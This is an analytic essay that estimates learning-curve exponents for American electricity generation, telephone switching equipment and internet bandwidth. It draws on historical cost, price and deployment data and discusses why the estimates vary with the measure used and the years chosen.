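Cumulative output doubled between 1960 and 1970, and the real price fell by 28%. Cumulative output doubled again by 1982, but the real price rose by 57%, which an analyst would have had no reason to expect from the earlier data.

Prices then fell again, from 11.0 cents in 1982 to 7.7 cents in 2000, which on its own gives an α of 0.48. Most of this fall only reversed the earlier rise, so an analyst with only those 18 years of data might wrongly conclude that electricity was still following its old learning curve. By 2011 the price was back up to 8.8 cents, and the annual average never fell below its 1970 level between 1971 and 2011.

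Smil dates the end of the decline to around 2000, thirty years later than the EIA figures suggest. Comparing only 1950 with 2000 leaves out the rise and fall in between. The long decline does not appear to have resumed since. Before adjusting for inflation, the household price rose from an average of 16.8 cents in 2023 to 18.9 cents in February 2026, according to US Inflation Calculator's *Inflation Adjusted Electricity Prices*.

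### What made generation cheaper

McNerney and colleagues calculated the cost of a kilowatt-hour from its physical and financial components:

cost = operation and maintenance + (coal price + transport) / (energy content × efficiency) + (construction cost × repayment rate) / (capacity factor × 8,760)

The second term is fuel. Energy content is the heat in a given weight of coal, and efficiency is the share of that heat the plant turns into electricity. The third term is capital. Construction cost is the cost of the plant per kilowatt of capacity, and the repayment rate is the share of that cost the owner pays back each year, including interest. The capacity factor is the plant's output as a share of what it would produce at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year.

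They then worked out how much each component contributed to the fall in cost before 1970 and the rise afterward. A negative figure means the component pushed cost in the opposite direction.

| Component | Share of the fall, 1902–1970 | Share of the rise, 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal efficiency | 55% | 1% |
| Capacity factor | 26% | −5% |
| Construction cost | 12% | 88% |
| Operation and maintenance | 11% | 10% |
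| Coal transport | 3% | −16% |
| Coal price | −2% | −5% |
| Energy content of coal | −4% | 14% |
| Interest rate | −1% | 13% |

More than half of the fall came from burning less coal for each kilowatt-hour. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station, which opened in New York in 1882, turned about 2.5% of the heat in its coal into electricity. By 1960 the average American plant converted 32–34%. Engineers raised the temperature and pressure of the steam, which increases the share of heat that a turbine can convert into work. They also sent steam from partway through the turbine back to the boiler to be reheated, and reduced losses in boilers, turbines and generators.

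Busier plants contributed another quarter. Early power stations mostly supplied lighting, which customers needed for only a few hours a day, and the stations often stopped for maintenance. As factories and households found more uses for electricity, companies could spread the cost of a plant over more output. Suppose a plant costs $1,500 per kilowatt and the owner pays 8.9% of that each year, as on a thirty-year loan at 8%. The capital cost is then 6.1 cents per kilowatt-hour at a capacity factor of 25%, and 2.0 cents at 75%. This saving came partly from growth in demand and would have been available even if engineers had learned nothing about building plants.

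Construction cost per kilowatt fell by a factor of 5.4, but this accounts for only 12% of the decline. The components multiply one another, so the contribution of each depends on the values of the others at the time. McNerney and colleagues point out that cheaper construction would have contributed much more if efficiency and plant use had not also improved.

Construction became cheaper partly because generating units, each consisting of a boiler, turbine and generator, grew larger. A large unit needs less steel and labour per kilowatt than several small ones. McNerney and colleagues applied an estimate by the economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose that doubling a unit's size lowers its cost per kilowatt by about 12%. By that estimate, the growth in unit size between 1908 and 1970 would have cut construction costs by 42%. Costs actually fell by about 80%, so larger units would account for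 about a third of the decline, measured in logarithms. However, Joskow and Rose's data covered only 1960 to 1980, and their estimates varied widely with the type of plant. For some types, larger units cost more per kilowatt.

### Why the decline stopped

Efficiency stopped improving first. The steam cycle in a typical modern design can convert at most about 46% of the heat into work, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce this by a factor of about 0.7, to roughly 32%. Hotter steam at higher pressure would have raised the limit a little, but it required expensive materials. Raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel cost by 23%, whereas the industry's first 80 years had cut the fuel needed per kilowatt-hour by more than 90%. The American average has stayed at around 33% since about 1960. European and Japanese plants continued to improve, so physics was not the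 only constraint. Utilities also had to weigh the savings on fuel against the higher cost of a more efficient plant.

The capacity factor can't exceed 100%, and it stays well below that because demand varies through the day and the year. Modern coal plants typically run at 70–80%, which leaves little room for improvement.

Construction cost then stopped falling and doubled between 1970 and 1987. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and later laws required pollution controls. Joskow and Rose estimated that sulphur scrubbers add about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%, so needing both would add about 22%, far less than the doubling. New units also became smaller, which by the same scale estimate would have raised cost by about 41% between 1970 and 1989. Projects took longer, and construction productivity fell. Joskow and Rose still found a large increase that none of the measured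 factors explained.

Adjusting for cleaner electricity would make the reversal smaller but could not turn the rise into a fall, because the equipment for producing cleaner electricity adds only 22% to the cost of a plant.

Coal prices had a large but temporary effect. Between 1968 and 1978 they raised generating cost by 64%, nearly half of the total increase of 131%. By 2006 coal was slightly cheaper than in 1970, so a comparison of those two years shows almost no effect from fuel.

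*Forward into the Past* (1992) examines almost all American fossil-fuel generating capacity from 1948 to 1987 and also dates the change to the late 1960s. Until then, both fuel efficiency and output per worker had risen rapidly. In *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry*, the historian Richard Hirsh partly blames management. According to the bookseller Kinokuniya's synopsis, managers gave little attention to technological problems and concentrated on financial and public relations issues that seemed easier to handle. Hirsh argues that decades of success with conventional plants left the industry poorly prepared when the technology stopped improving.

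Even if construction costs fell again, the price of coal would limit how cheap coal-fired electricity could become. McNerney and colleagues found that coal prices had no long-term trend and moved much like a random walk, in which each year's change is unpredictable. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the total cost, so even if everything else became free, the cost of a kilowatt-hour would fall by only about 60%. A constant α implies that the cost keeps falling without limit, so at some point it must overstate the decline.

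### Exponents for different kinds of power plant

Most published studies estimate α for one type of power plant rather than for electricity as a whole. McDonald and Schrattenholzer collected many of the early estimates. Most of these use the cost or price per kilowatt of capacity, which excludes fuel and does not depend on how much the plant runs.

| Technology | Region and years | Measure | Learning rate | α |
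|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plants | OECD, 1975–1993 | per kW | 7.6% | 0.11 |
| Gas turbines | World, 1958–1963 | per kW | 22% | 0.36 |
| Gas turbines | World, 1963–1980 | per kW | 9.9% | 0.15 |
| Combined-cycle gas plants | World, 1981–1991 | per kW | −11% | −0.15 |
| Combined-cycle gas plants | World, 1991–1997 | per kW | 26% | 0.43 |
| Nuclear plants | OECD, 1975–1993 | per kW | 5.8% | 0.09 |
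| Hydroelectric plants | OECD, 1975–1993 | per kW | 1.4% | 0.02 |
| Wind | Germany, 1990–1998 | per kW | 8% | 0.12 |
| Wind | EU, 1980–1995 | per kWh | 18% | 0.29 |
| Wind | US, 1985–1994 | per kWh | 32% | 0.56 |
| Solar modules | World, 1968–1998 | per watt | 20% | 0.32 |

The estimates for wind depend heavily on whether cost is measured per kilowatt of capacity or per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A turbine that costs the same per kilowatt but stands in a windier place, or breaks down less often, produces cheaper electricity. McDonald and Schrattenholzer therefore expect a higher learning rate per kilowatt-hour than per kilowatt whenever plants come to run more of the time, especially if fuel costs little or nothing. Higher capacity factors also produced a quarter of the savings in the coal record, and a construction cost per kilowatt would not include those savings.

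Coal plants have a low exponent, and controlling for scale lowers it further. Joskow and Rose controlled for unit size, pollution equipment and several other factors, and found learning rates of only 1.0–6.4% for American plants built between 1960 and 1980. McNerney and colleagues plotted construction cost against both the number of coal units and the total capacity built. Few plants were built during the 1990s, and when the data resume, costs are close to their 1980s level. Wright's law predicts this when little is produced, but costs had been rising since 1970, so the data don't support a positive α in those years.

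For gas turbines, the learning rate fell by more than half after 1963. Some energy modellers therefore use a lower learning rate once a technology matures, but they have to choose when to switch, and McDonald and Schrattenholzer consider such boundaries largely arbitrary.

Combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat from a gas turbine to run a steam turbine, show why an exponent estimated from prices may not hold for costs. Their prices rose with cumulative capacity in the 1980s and fell steeply in the 1990s, possibly because a few manufacturers dominated the market and kept prices high at first. If so, neither the negative exponent for the 1980s nor the high one for the 1990s measures how cost changed.

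The sources disagree on nuclear power. McDonald and Schrattenholzer, using a data set made for energy modelling, estimate that costs fall slightly with each doubling. Farmer and Lafond write that nuclear costs have tended to rise worldwide, and that even a forecast of constant costs seems optimistic. Atouife and Jenkins also describe rising costs, but cite South Korea as evidence that a country can achieve learning locally. McDonald and Schrattenholzer's positive α is therefore a poor basis for a forecast. But a negative α doesn't show that building reactors makes them more expensive, because costs can also jump when regulators change the product by requiring a safer plant.

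A 2015 review of eleven generating technologies by Rubin, Azevedo, Jaramillo and Yeh found a similar pattern. According to Ouassou and colleagues' summary, fossil-fuel plants had lower learning rates than renewables, and the estimates for them varied less. For wind, Ouassou and colleagues cite a global estimate of 9.8% per doubling, measured by the cost of electricity, which is an α of 0.15. That α is about half the older European figure in the same unit and about a quarter of the American one.

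Wind costs may also be approaching a floor. *Agent-Based Macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (Youngman, Lopes Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses projections in which the global cost of wind power falls to $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and gradually approaches $35, so it could fall by at most another 19% after 2050, however much wind power is deployed. In the same projections, the cost of solar electricity falls to between $3 and $15 per megawatt-hour by 2050 and shows no sign of a floor.

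### Solar modules and solar electricity

Solar modules have some of the most consistent estimates of any energy technology. Our World in Data's endpoints for 1976 to 2019 give an α of 0.39, and the 2015 review by Rubin and colleagues reports an average learning rate of 23%, or an α of 0.38. Individual studies still differ by a factor of four. Estimates also depend on the choice of endpoints, even when the data fit a straight line almost perfectly. McDonald and Schrattenholzer calculated a learning rate from every possible pair of years in a record with an R² of 0.99, and most of the rates for periods ending in the last 15 years fell between 18% and 25%.

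These exponents are for solar modules, which manufacturers make in large automated plants and sell around the world, so an improvement in one country can soon lower prices in others. A solar power station also needs mounting frames, wiring, inverters to convert the current, land, permits, labour and finance. Atouife and Jenkins note that these other costs often fall more slowly and depend more on local experience. For rooftop systems, costs such as permits and installation remain much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

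Suppose modules are half the initial cost of a solar station and have an α of 0.39, while everything else has an α of 0.15. After a 100-fold increase in deployment, the cost of the whole station falls by 67%, which is an α of 0.24. Modules then make up a quarter of the cost, so over the next 100-fold increase the station's α is 0.19. The station's α continues to fall towards 0.15 as modules become a smaller part of the total.

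According to Farmer and Lafond, the cost of solar electricity also depends on sunlight, interest rates and local installation costs, and no consistent historical data exist on the costs other than modules. A few early estimates show solar electricity becoming cheaper faster than modules did. McDonald and Schrattenholzer list a learning rate of 35% for the cost per kilowatt-hour in the EU from 1985 to 1995, compared with 21% for modules there from 1976 to 1996. But the electricity record covers only half as many years, when solar power was still a tiny industry, and it measures experience by electricity produced instead of capacity sold.

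A power system also has to supply customers at night, which requires storage, other power stations or long transmission lines. The module price includes none of these. Between 1976 and 2011, solar modules became much cheaper, while the average real price of American electricity went from 8.7 to 8.8 cents. Solar supplied too little electricity to lower the average much in those years, but an exponent of 0.39 for modules is clearly not an exponent for electricity.

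### A range for electricity

A defensible range for electricity is an α of 0.2 to 0.4, or a learning rate of 13% to 24%. The lower end is close to the figure for coal generating cost from 1902 to 2006, including the reversal. The upper end is close to Fisher's estimate for price during the decades of decline. Estimates for generating cost up to 1970 lie between them, at 0.27 to 0.35. A few price estimates are higher, but one covers only ten years and has a very wide error band, and another probably describes only households and depends on output before 1902, for which data are missing.

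The width of this range matters in practice. McDonald and Schrattenholzer give the example of a new technology that costs $2,000 per kilowatt and must fall to $1,000 to compete. Manufacturers would have to add 9 gigawatts of capacity to reach that price at a learning rate of 20%, but 96 gigawatts at a rate of 10%.

The choice of years affects the estimate more than anything else. Adding output from before 1902 raises α for coal generation from 0.27 to 0.35, and switching from generating cost to retail price raises it to roughly 0.4 or 0.5. Starting the data in 1970 makes α negative. An analyst in 1970 who used an α of 0.35 and correctly predicted how much electricity Americans would use by 2006 would have expected coal-fired power to cost about 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, but it cost 4.9 cents.

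## Estimating the exponent for telephone switching

Price indexes for American telephone switches go back to the 1960s, and a combined index for switching and transmission equipment goes back to 1947. However, no published series appears to track cumulative lines installed, calls switched or switch capacity built. We can therefore measure how fast switches became cheaper, but we can only put bounds on α.

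### From operators to digital exchanges

A switch connects one telephone line to another for the length of a call. The job gets harder as a network grows, because the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections.

Operators at first switched telephone calls by hand. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how an "A" operator watched for a lamp that meant a caller was waiting, took the request and usually passed it to a "B" operator, who completed the connection. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets.

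Manual switching became more expensive per line as exchanges grew. Feigenbaum and Gross approximate its cost as proportional to the square of the number of subscribers, so doubling the subscribers doubles the cost of serving each one. On a learning curve, that would be an α of −1. The approximation probably overstates how fast costs rose, since most people call only a few others, but AT&T, which ran most of the American network, did worry about running out of qualified operators.

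Costs could fall even when the exchange stayed the same size. Purple Motes' *opex per phone fell 4% per year, 1880 to 1916* (2010) compares companies that had 500 to 2,000 telephones in 1880 and in 1916, and finds that real operating expenses per telephone fell by about 4% a year, or 77% overall. Automatic switching can't explain this, because it served only about 4% of American telephones in 1915.

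Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic switch in 1889. In later versions, each turn of a telephone dial sent electrical pulses that moved a series of selectors until they reached the right line. AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919. It had found no material savings in early tests, and its telephones, directories and billing were designed for calls handled by an operator. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that in cities of up to 100,000 people, conversion to dial cut the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%.

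Their figures for the whole industry give rough estimates of α for labour. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones grew about tenfold, annual calls sixfold and employment fivefold. Labour per telephone halved, which gives α = ln 2/ln 10 = 0.30. Labour per call fell by only a sixth, which gives α = ln 1.2/ln 6 = 0.10. The estimate for telephones is three times as high because each telephone carried fewer calls in 1937 than in 1902. Both estimates use telephones in service or annual calls instead of cumulative totals, and they include linemen and clerks as well as operators.

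Electronic switches reached the market in 1965 but spread slowly. The large savings came in the mid to late 1970s with digital switches, which convert speech into numbers and route it with computer chips instead of moving parts.

### What happened to the price of switches

The best price series is in Byrne and Corrado's *Prices for Communications Equipment* (2015). It covers central-office switches, the large machines in telephone exchanges. Prices up to 1982 come from work by the economists Kenneth Flamm and Robert Gordon, based on AT&T records. For 1982 to 1996, Byrne and Corrado use a hedonic index by Kent Currie, and for 1996 to 2002 they use costs per line from the research firm Gartner. After 2002 they extend the earlier trend, so those years add no evidence.

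The table adjusts their index for inflation with the US consumer price index.

| Years | Change in switch price, current dollars | Change after inflation | Average real fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1974 | +41% | −10% | 1% |
| 1974–1980 | −38% | −63% | 15% |
| 1980–1985 | −1% | −24% | 5% |
| 1985–1996 | −60% | −73% | 11% |
| 1996–2002 | −46% | −53% | 12% |

Over the whole period the real price fell by 97%, or about 31-fold. It barely changed for nine years, then fell by almost two-thirds in the six years when digital switches arrived. Steady growth in deployment could not produce that pattern with a constant α.

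The total also depends heavily on the last two years. If the record stops in 2000, the real price falls 18-fold instead of 31-fold. The index fell by 31% in 2001 alone, during a slump in the telecommunications industry, when suppliers may have cut their margins as well as their costs.

Byrne and Corrado left out the last two years of Currie's original index because the sample was too small. The index drops from 207 in 1996 to 58 in 1997, then rises to 88 in 1998. They also mention a Gartner analyst's estimate that a line cost about $35 in 2006. That would mean the cost fell 22% a year, far faster than the 8.7% they assume after 2002.

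### The gap between quality-adjusted and official indexes

Official price indexes missed most of this decline. Gordon's *Detailed Product-by-product Annual Listing of Alternative and Official Price Indexes* (1990) compares Flamm's index for switching and transmission equipment with the one that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) used. Between 1947 and 1983, Flamm's index fell by 72% in current dollars, while the official index nearly tripled. The main difference is that Flamm accounted for the capacity of newly installed systems.

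After adjusting for inflation, Flamm's index fell by 94% and the official index by 34%. In logarithms, the first decline is about seven times as large as the second. If deployment is measured in lines, the α estimated from Flamm's index is therefore about seven times the α estimated from the official index, whatever the missing line count is.

The gap continued after 1985 for communications equipment as a whole, which also includes mobile phones, satellites and data networks. Byrne and Corrado's price index for American production fell by 9.8% a year from 1985 to 2009, while the official producer price index fell by 0.2% a year. Over the full period, the first index fell by more than 90% and the second by about 5%. The gap widened from 2010 to 2014, according to an update from the Federal Reserve (2015), with prices falling by 13.4% a year on Byrne and Corrado's measure and by 2.5% on the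 BEA's.

The official figures for switches improved when BEA adopted research by Bruce Grimm, one of its economists. The economist Mark Doms reports that Grimm found that switch prices fell by an average of 9.1% a year. BEA's index for all communications equipment, which included Grimm's results, still fell by only 2.1% a year during the 1990s.

### Bounds on the exponent

Measuring deployment by the number of lines, the most obvious measure, gives an implausibly high α. Suppose the number of American lines quadrupled between 1965 and 2002, and telephone companies also replaced the switching equipment for twice that final number of lines. If the cumulative total in 1965, counting replacements, equalled the number of lines then in service, it grew 12-fold by 2002. A 31-fold fall in price then gives α = ln 31/ln 12 = 1.4, or a learning rate of 62%. These assumptions lean towards high growth,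 and slower growth would make α even higher.

An α above 1 suggests a problem with the estimate, probably that the price is adjusted for quality but the quantity is not. A digital line in 2002 offered services that an electromechanical line in 1965 did not, such as caller ID. Currie's part of the index treats better equipment as a lower price, but a count of lines leaves out those improvements.

Quality-adjusted switch capacity matches the price index better. When deployment is counted in output, α = h/(s + h), where s is the growth rate of real spending on switches and h is the rate at which their real price falls. The logarithmic rate h is 8.2% a year if the record ends in 2000 and 9.3% if it ends in 2002. Real spending on switches alone is uncertain, so the table shows a range of values for s.

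| Annual growth in real spending on switches | α, 1965–2000 | α, 1965–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.5% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.48 |

A reasonable range for α is 0.5 to 1, which corresponds to a learning rate of 29% to 50%. An α much below 0.5 would require real spending to grow by more than 10% a year, which would multiply it about 40-fold over 37 years. If real spending shrank, α would be above 1. The choice of end year matters little because a faster fall in price also means faster growth in capacity.

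A weakness of this method is that the price index affects both cost and deployment. With spending growth of 5% a year, the official index for 1947 to 1983 gives an α of about 0.19, and Flamm's index gives 0.61. The data are also insufficient to estimate a standard error, because there is no independent annual series for deployment.

Even a good estimate of α for switches would overstate the fall in the cost of telephone service. Companies also had to maintain wires, send bills and answer customers, and cheaper switches did little to reduce those costs. Purple Motes' *u s telephone companies reported costs* (2010) found that a broad measure of telephone companies' real operating expenses fell by only 1.7% a year from 1988 to 2007. It also found no sign in the companies' accounts of large gains from information technology, and little change since the mid-1990s in the number of lines per switch.

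### Tariffs and the New York to London call

Regulators approved the tariffs that telephone customers paid, and these could move differently from the cost of a call. For most of the twentieth century, American regulators used rate-of-return regulation, which let a company cover its costs and earn a limited return on its capital. Automation added to that capital. Feigenbaum and Gross found newspaper reports of companies that cut their operating staff when they introduced dial service but raised their rates, citing the cost of the new equipment.

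Regulators also had to divide the cost of local wires and switches, which carried both local and long-distance calls, because states regulated local service and the Federal Communications Commission regulated interstate service. *The Role of Costing as a Ratemaking Tool in an Environment* describes separations, the procedure for deciding how much of a company's cost interstate prices should cover. A change in that share can raise one tariff and lower another without changing the cost of any call. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, AT&T took advantage of the split by shifting fixed costs to the states, which regulated it more strictly, to justify higher local rates.

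The price of a three-minute call between New York and London is a popular example of falling communication costs, but tariffs like this one can be a misleading measure of cost. American Heritage's *Rule No. 5* (2026) attributes the steep part of the decline to computers, which replaced many operators and manual switchboards, and to integrated circuits, which replaced much manual wiring. It also reports that overseas calls from the United States increased 125-fold between 1960 and 1985.

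If the real price of the call fell by 90% over those 25 years, and we use annual overseas calls in place of a running total, then α = ln 10/ln 125 = 0.48, or a learning rate of 28%. This looks like a reasonable learning curve, but it may be weak evidence about cost.

For example, suppose customers paid $10 for the call in 1960, of which $4 covered its cost and $6 went towards local service and profit. In 1985 they paid $1, of which 80 cents covered the cost. The price fell tenfold but the cost only fivefold, so the α for cost is 0.33 and the learning rate is 21%. The rest of the price decline came from a smaller cross-subsidy to local service and a lower profit margin.

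Lower prices also encourage people to make more calls. If each 1% cut in price raises the number of calls by about 2%, and a regulator cuts the tariff tenfold, calls will increase about 100-fold. An analyst would calculate an α of 0.5 from those figures even if the cost of providing a call had not changed. In that case, α would only measure how strongly customers respond to price.

The cost of the London call also depends on much more than switching. Byrne and Corrado report that a typical Intelsat satellite carried 240 telephone circuits in 1965 and 15,000 in 1985, so cheaper transmission probably explains part of any fall in that cost.

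Competition makes the later record even harder to interpret. The US government broke up AT&T's monopoly in 1984, and regulators began to replace rate-of-return regulation with price caps, which limit what a company may charge instead of what it may earn. Prices of ordinary telephone handsets rose by about 4% a year from 1963 to 1985, then fell by about 12% a year. Handsets improved, but the sudden reversal suggests that competition also reduced margins.

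Sirbu, Greenwald and colleagues warn against attributing the new technologies that appeared after 1984 to the break-up. *Problems in Applying Productivity Measurement* argues that much of the causation ran the other way, because cheap electronics made it easier for other companies to enter the telephone business, which helped bring about both the break-up and the new form of regulation.

### Progress imported from semiconductors

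Digital switches became cheaper partly because the chips in them did, and chip makers gained most of their experience from making chips for computers and other products. No published study appears to measure how much of the fall in switch prices came from chips, but comparing the periods before and after digital switches were introduced gives a rough range for that share.

From 1974 to 2002, the real price of switches fell by 11.9% a year in logarithms. In the nine years before that, when most switches were still electromechanical, it fell by 1.1% a year. If that slow trend would otherwise have continued, digital electronics account for about 90% of the decline after 1974. But Flamm's combined index for switching and transmission fell by 8.8% a year from 1947 to 1965, before electronic switches were on sale. If that faster trend would have continued, digital electronics account for only about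 a quarter of the decline. Both figures overstate the contribution of chips, because they include the effects of software, better switch design and stronger competition.

If chips matter this much, cumulative telephone lines are the wrong measure of experience. Suppose switch makers have bought 5% of all the chips ever produced, then double their cumulative purchases while other customers buy nothing more. Cumulative chip production rises by only 5%. At the α of 0.85 estimated for transistors, chips become 4% cheaper. An analyst who applied the same α to telephone deployment would expect a fall of 45%.

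The telephone industry's own decisions still affected when it benefited from advances in electronics. In Gordon's listing, computer prices fell more than 700-fold in current dollars between 1951 and 1983, while Flamm's index of telephone equipment prices fell less than threefold. Both industries could use the new electronics, but telephone companies adopted them much more slowly. Once they did, switch prices fell quickly, and the drop reflected years of progress in another industry as well as telephone companies' own experience with switches.

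## Estimating the exponent for internet bandwidth

Unlike telephone switching, internet bandwidth has a price series and a separate record of use. Wholesale prices in the United States go back to 1998, and traffic estimates to 1990. However, "the cost of bandwidth" can mean at least four things, which became cheaper at very different rates. The price record also begins only two years before a crash in the telecommunications industry, when carriers sold bandwidth for less than it had cost to build.

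### Four costs of bandwidth

The cost of transmission equipment fell fastest. *Growth in the "New Economy"* (Galbi, 2000) lists the construction cost and capacity of transatlantic fibre cables. Per gigabit per second (Gbps) of capacity, a cable from 1989 cost $367 million and one due in 2000 cost $3 million. The newer cable cost nearly four times as much to build but could carry about 450 times as much data. After adjusting for inflation, these figures give an α of 0.86, measured against the total capacity of all the listed cables.

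Companies can also lease a private line of fixed capacity between two places. Internet transit is a different wholesale product: one network pays another to carry its traffic to and from the rest of the internet. The seller charges per megabit per second (Mbps), based on a rate close to the customer's peak use. The table gives prices in current dollars. The transit prices come from DrPeering's *Internet Transit Pricing Historical And Projected* (2010).

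| Cost | Years | Start and end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic cable, per Gbps of capacity | 1989–2000 | $367 million to $3 million | 35% |
| Leased 45 Mbps long-distance line, per month | 1995–1999 | $5,830 to $4,750 | 5% |
| Internet transit, per Mbps per month | 1998–2006 | $1,200 to $50 | 33% |

Transit prices fell much faster than leased-line prices, probably because transit offers are easier to compare. Every transit provider sells access to the same internet, so a customer can switch to a cheaper provider. A leased line connects two particular buildings, and there may be few companies with cables near both. Galbi adds that a local network costs a lot to build but little to run, which gives its owners a strong reason to avoid price wars.

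Averages for leased lines can also be misleading. Between 1990 and 1999, the average price of local lines between telephone exchanges fell from $161 to $60 per Mbps, while the capacity in use grew 16-fold. After inflation, this gives an α of 0.45. But the price of a 45 Mbps line rose slightly, from $16.17 to $17.49 per Mbps, which gives an α of only 0.06 after inflation. The average fell mostly because customers moved from small lines to large ones, which cost less per Mbps.

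The price of a household subscription depends least on the cost of long-distance transmission. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates that American households paid a little under $20 a month for internet access in 2000. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) calculates that transit for a typical broadband user cost only $3 a month. This assumes a transit price of $150 per Mbps and a provider that allowed for twice the user's average traffic of about 0.01 Mbps. Most of the remaining cost was in the local network, so free transit would hardly have changed the bill.

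The $3 wouldn't necessarily have shrunk much as transit became cheaper, either. If each household's traffic had grown by 50% a year from 2002, it would have needed about 0.5 Mbps by 2010, which would have cost $2.56 a month at that year's transit price of $5 per Mbps. The provider's transit cost per household would have fallen by only 15%, even though the price per Mbps fell by 97%.

An α estimated from household prices also depends on whether the price is per subscription or per Mbps. If a subscription stays at $40 a month while its speed rises from 1 to 10 Mbps, the price per Mbps falls by 90%. As with telephone tariffs, neither price measures the cost of providing the service.

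### More data through the same fibre

An optical fibre carries data as pulses of light. Until the mid-1990s, commercial systems sent only one wavelength, or colour, through each fibre. Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends many at once, each carrying its own data. According to *Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*, the first commercial WDM systems used eight wavelengths of 2.5 Gbps each, and engineers soon doubled and then quadrupled the number of wavelengths.

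By 2002, a single fibre could carry 80 wavelengths of about 10 Gbps each, or 800 Gbps in total. Odlyzko calculated that all the traffic on American internet backbones, the long-distance links between major networks, averaged about 300 Gbps, so in principle one fibre could have carried all of it.

This progress let carriers add capacity by installing faster lasers and receivers at the ends of existing fibres, so they had to lay much less new cable. Long-distance carriers increased their fibre mileage by only 77% between 1990 and 1998, according to Galbi's figures. Routers, the machines that direct data between links, also improved. By 2000, carriers could buy a router that handled 160 Gbps and took up half an equipment rack.

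*How much of the global information and communication explosion* found a similar pattern across digital technology as a whole. Between 1986 and 2007, better technology contributed two to six times as much to the growth of information and communication capacity as additional devices did.

### Exponents from transit prices

William Norton, who runs DrPeering, collected transit prices informally at meetings of network operators. The prices fell from $1,200 per Mbps in 1998 to $5 in 2010, or about 37% a year. DrPeering reports an average decline of 61%, which doesn't match its own figures. Its prices for 2011 to 2015 are forecasts made in 2010, so they don't belong in an estimate of α.

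Many transit contracts are confidential, and DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?* says the price figures have always caused heated debate. Prices also vary with volume. In *Current street prices for US Internet Transit* (2004), Norton reported about $125 per Mbps for a commitment of 1 Mbps and $30 per Mbps for 1,000 Mbps. The main series lists $90 for that year. If the 2006 price were wrong by a factor of two, α for 1998 to 2006 would change by 0.13.

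For deployment, Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that American backbones carried 5,000 to 8,000 terabytes in December 1998. Odlyzko later estimated 80,000 to 140,000 terabytes for December 2002. *Internet pipes not ready to burst* (2007) gives 450,000 to 800,000 terabytes a month for 2006, based on a project that combined data from more than 100 websites.

These are monthly flows, so we have to add them up. If we take the middle of each range and assume steady growth between the dates, cumulative traffic rose from about 90,000 terabytes at the end of 1998 to 15.5 million at the end of 2006, a 173-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings. The real price of transit fell 30-fold, so α = ln 30/ln 173 = 0.66, and the learning rate is 37%. Given the ranges in the traffic estimates, α could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.72.

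A regression on first differences gives almost the same result, an α of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.09 and a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.87. The true uncertainty is larger because the annual traffic figures between 2002 and 2006 are interpolated.

International capacity in use is a second measure of deployment. It is close to a running total, since it leaves out only the capacity that carriers have retired. Capacity Media's *Subsea special subsea cable market trends* reports 11.1 terabits per second in 2007 and 67 in 2011. TeleGeography's *Transport Networks Executive Summary* (2023) reports 3,900 in 2022.

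London transit prices are a suitable match for this capacity because much international traffic passes through the city. Transit there cost $13 per Mbps in 2008, according to Fierce Network's *IP transit prices fall sharply*, and $1 in 2015, according to ISPreview's *The Falling Cost of International Internet Data Transit and its Impact* (2015). TeleGeography's *Outlook for IP transit prices in 2018* reports that prices fell a further 15% a year to 2018.

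| Transit price | Measure of deployment | Years | Growth in deployment | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, $1,200 to $50 | Cumulative US traffic | 1998–2006 | 173-fold | 0.66 |
| US, $1,200 to $50 | Monthly US traffic | 1998–2006 | 95-fold | 0.74 |
| US, $1,200 to $5 | Cumulative US traffic | 1998–2010 | 980-fold | 0.84 |
| London, $13 to $1 | International capacity in use | 2008–2015 | 17-fold | 0.94 |
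| London, down 15% a year | International capacity in use | 2015–2018 | 3-fold | 0.49 |

The exponents are adjusted for US inflation. The estimate for 1998 to 2010 assumes that traffic grew by 50% a year after 2006, the lower end of the range Odlyzko gave for 2008 in *Internet evolution and misleading networking myths*. The London estimates assume that capacity grew steadily between the years with data.

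The α for London in 2008 to 2015 is high partly because the $13 price was for a 1 Gbps port and the $1 price was for a 10 Gbps port, which is cheaper per Mbps. Fierce Network reports that over five years the prices of the two sizes fell by 28% and 30% a year, while a customer who moved from the smaller to the larger saved 35% a year, partly through a bulk discount.

### Why steep price falls give a moderate exponent

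From 1998 to 2006, the real price of transit fell by about 35% a year. The cost of coal-fired electricity fell by only about 3% a year from 1902 to 1970, yet its α of 0.27 to 0.35 is around half that of transit. By Sahal's identity, α is the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative output, and cumulative internet traffic grew by about 90% a year, while cumulative electricity output grew by 10–13%.

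In Odlyzko's example, traffic grows by 50% and the unit cost falls by 33%, so total spending stays the same and α is 1. If traffic doubles instead and the unit cost still falls by 33%, α is 0.58 and spending rises by a third. In 1995 and 1996, when American backbone traffic grew roughly tenfold each year, even a 50% annual fall in unit cost would have given an α of only 0.30.

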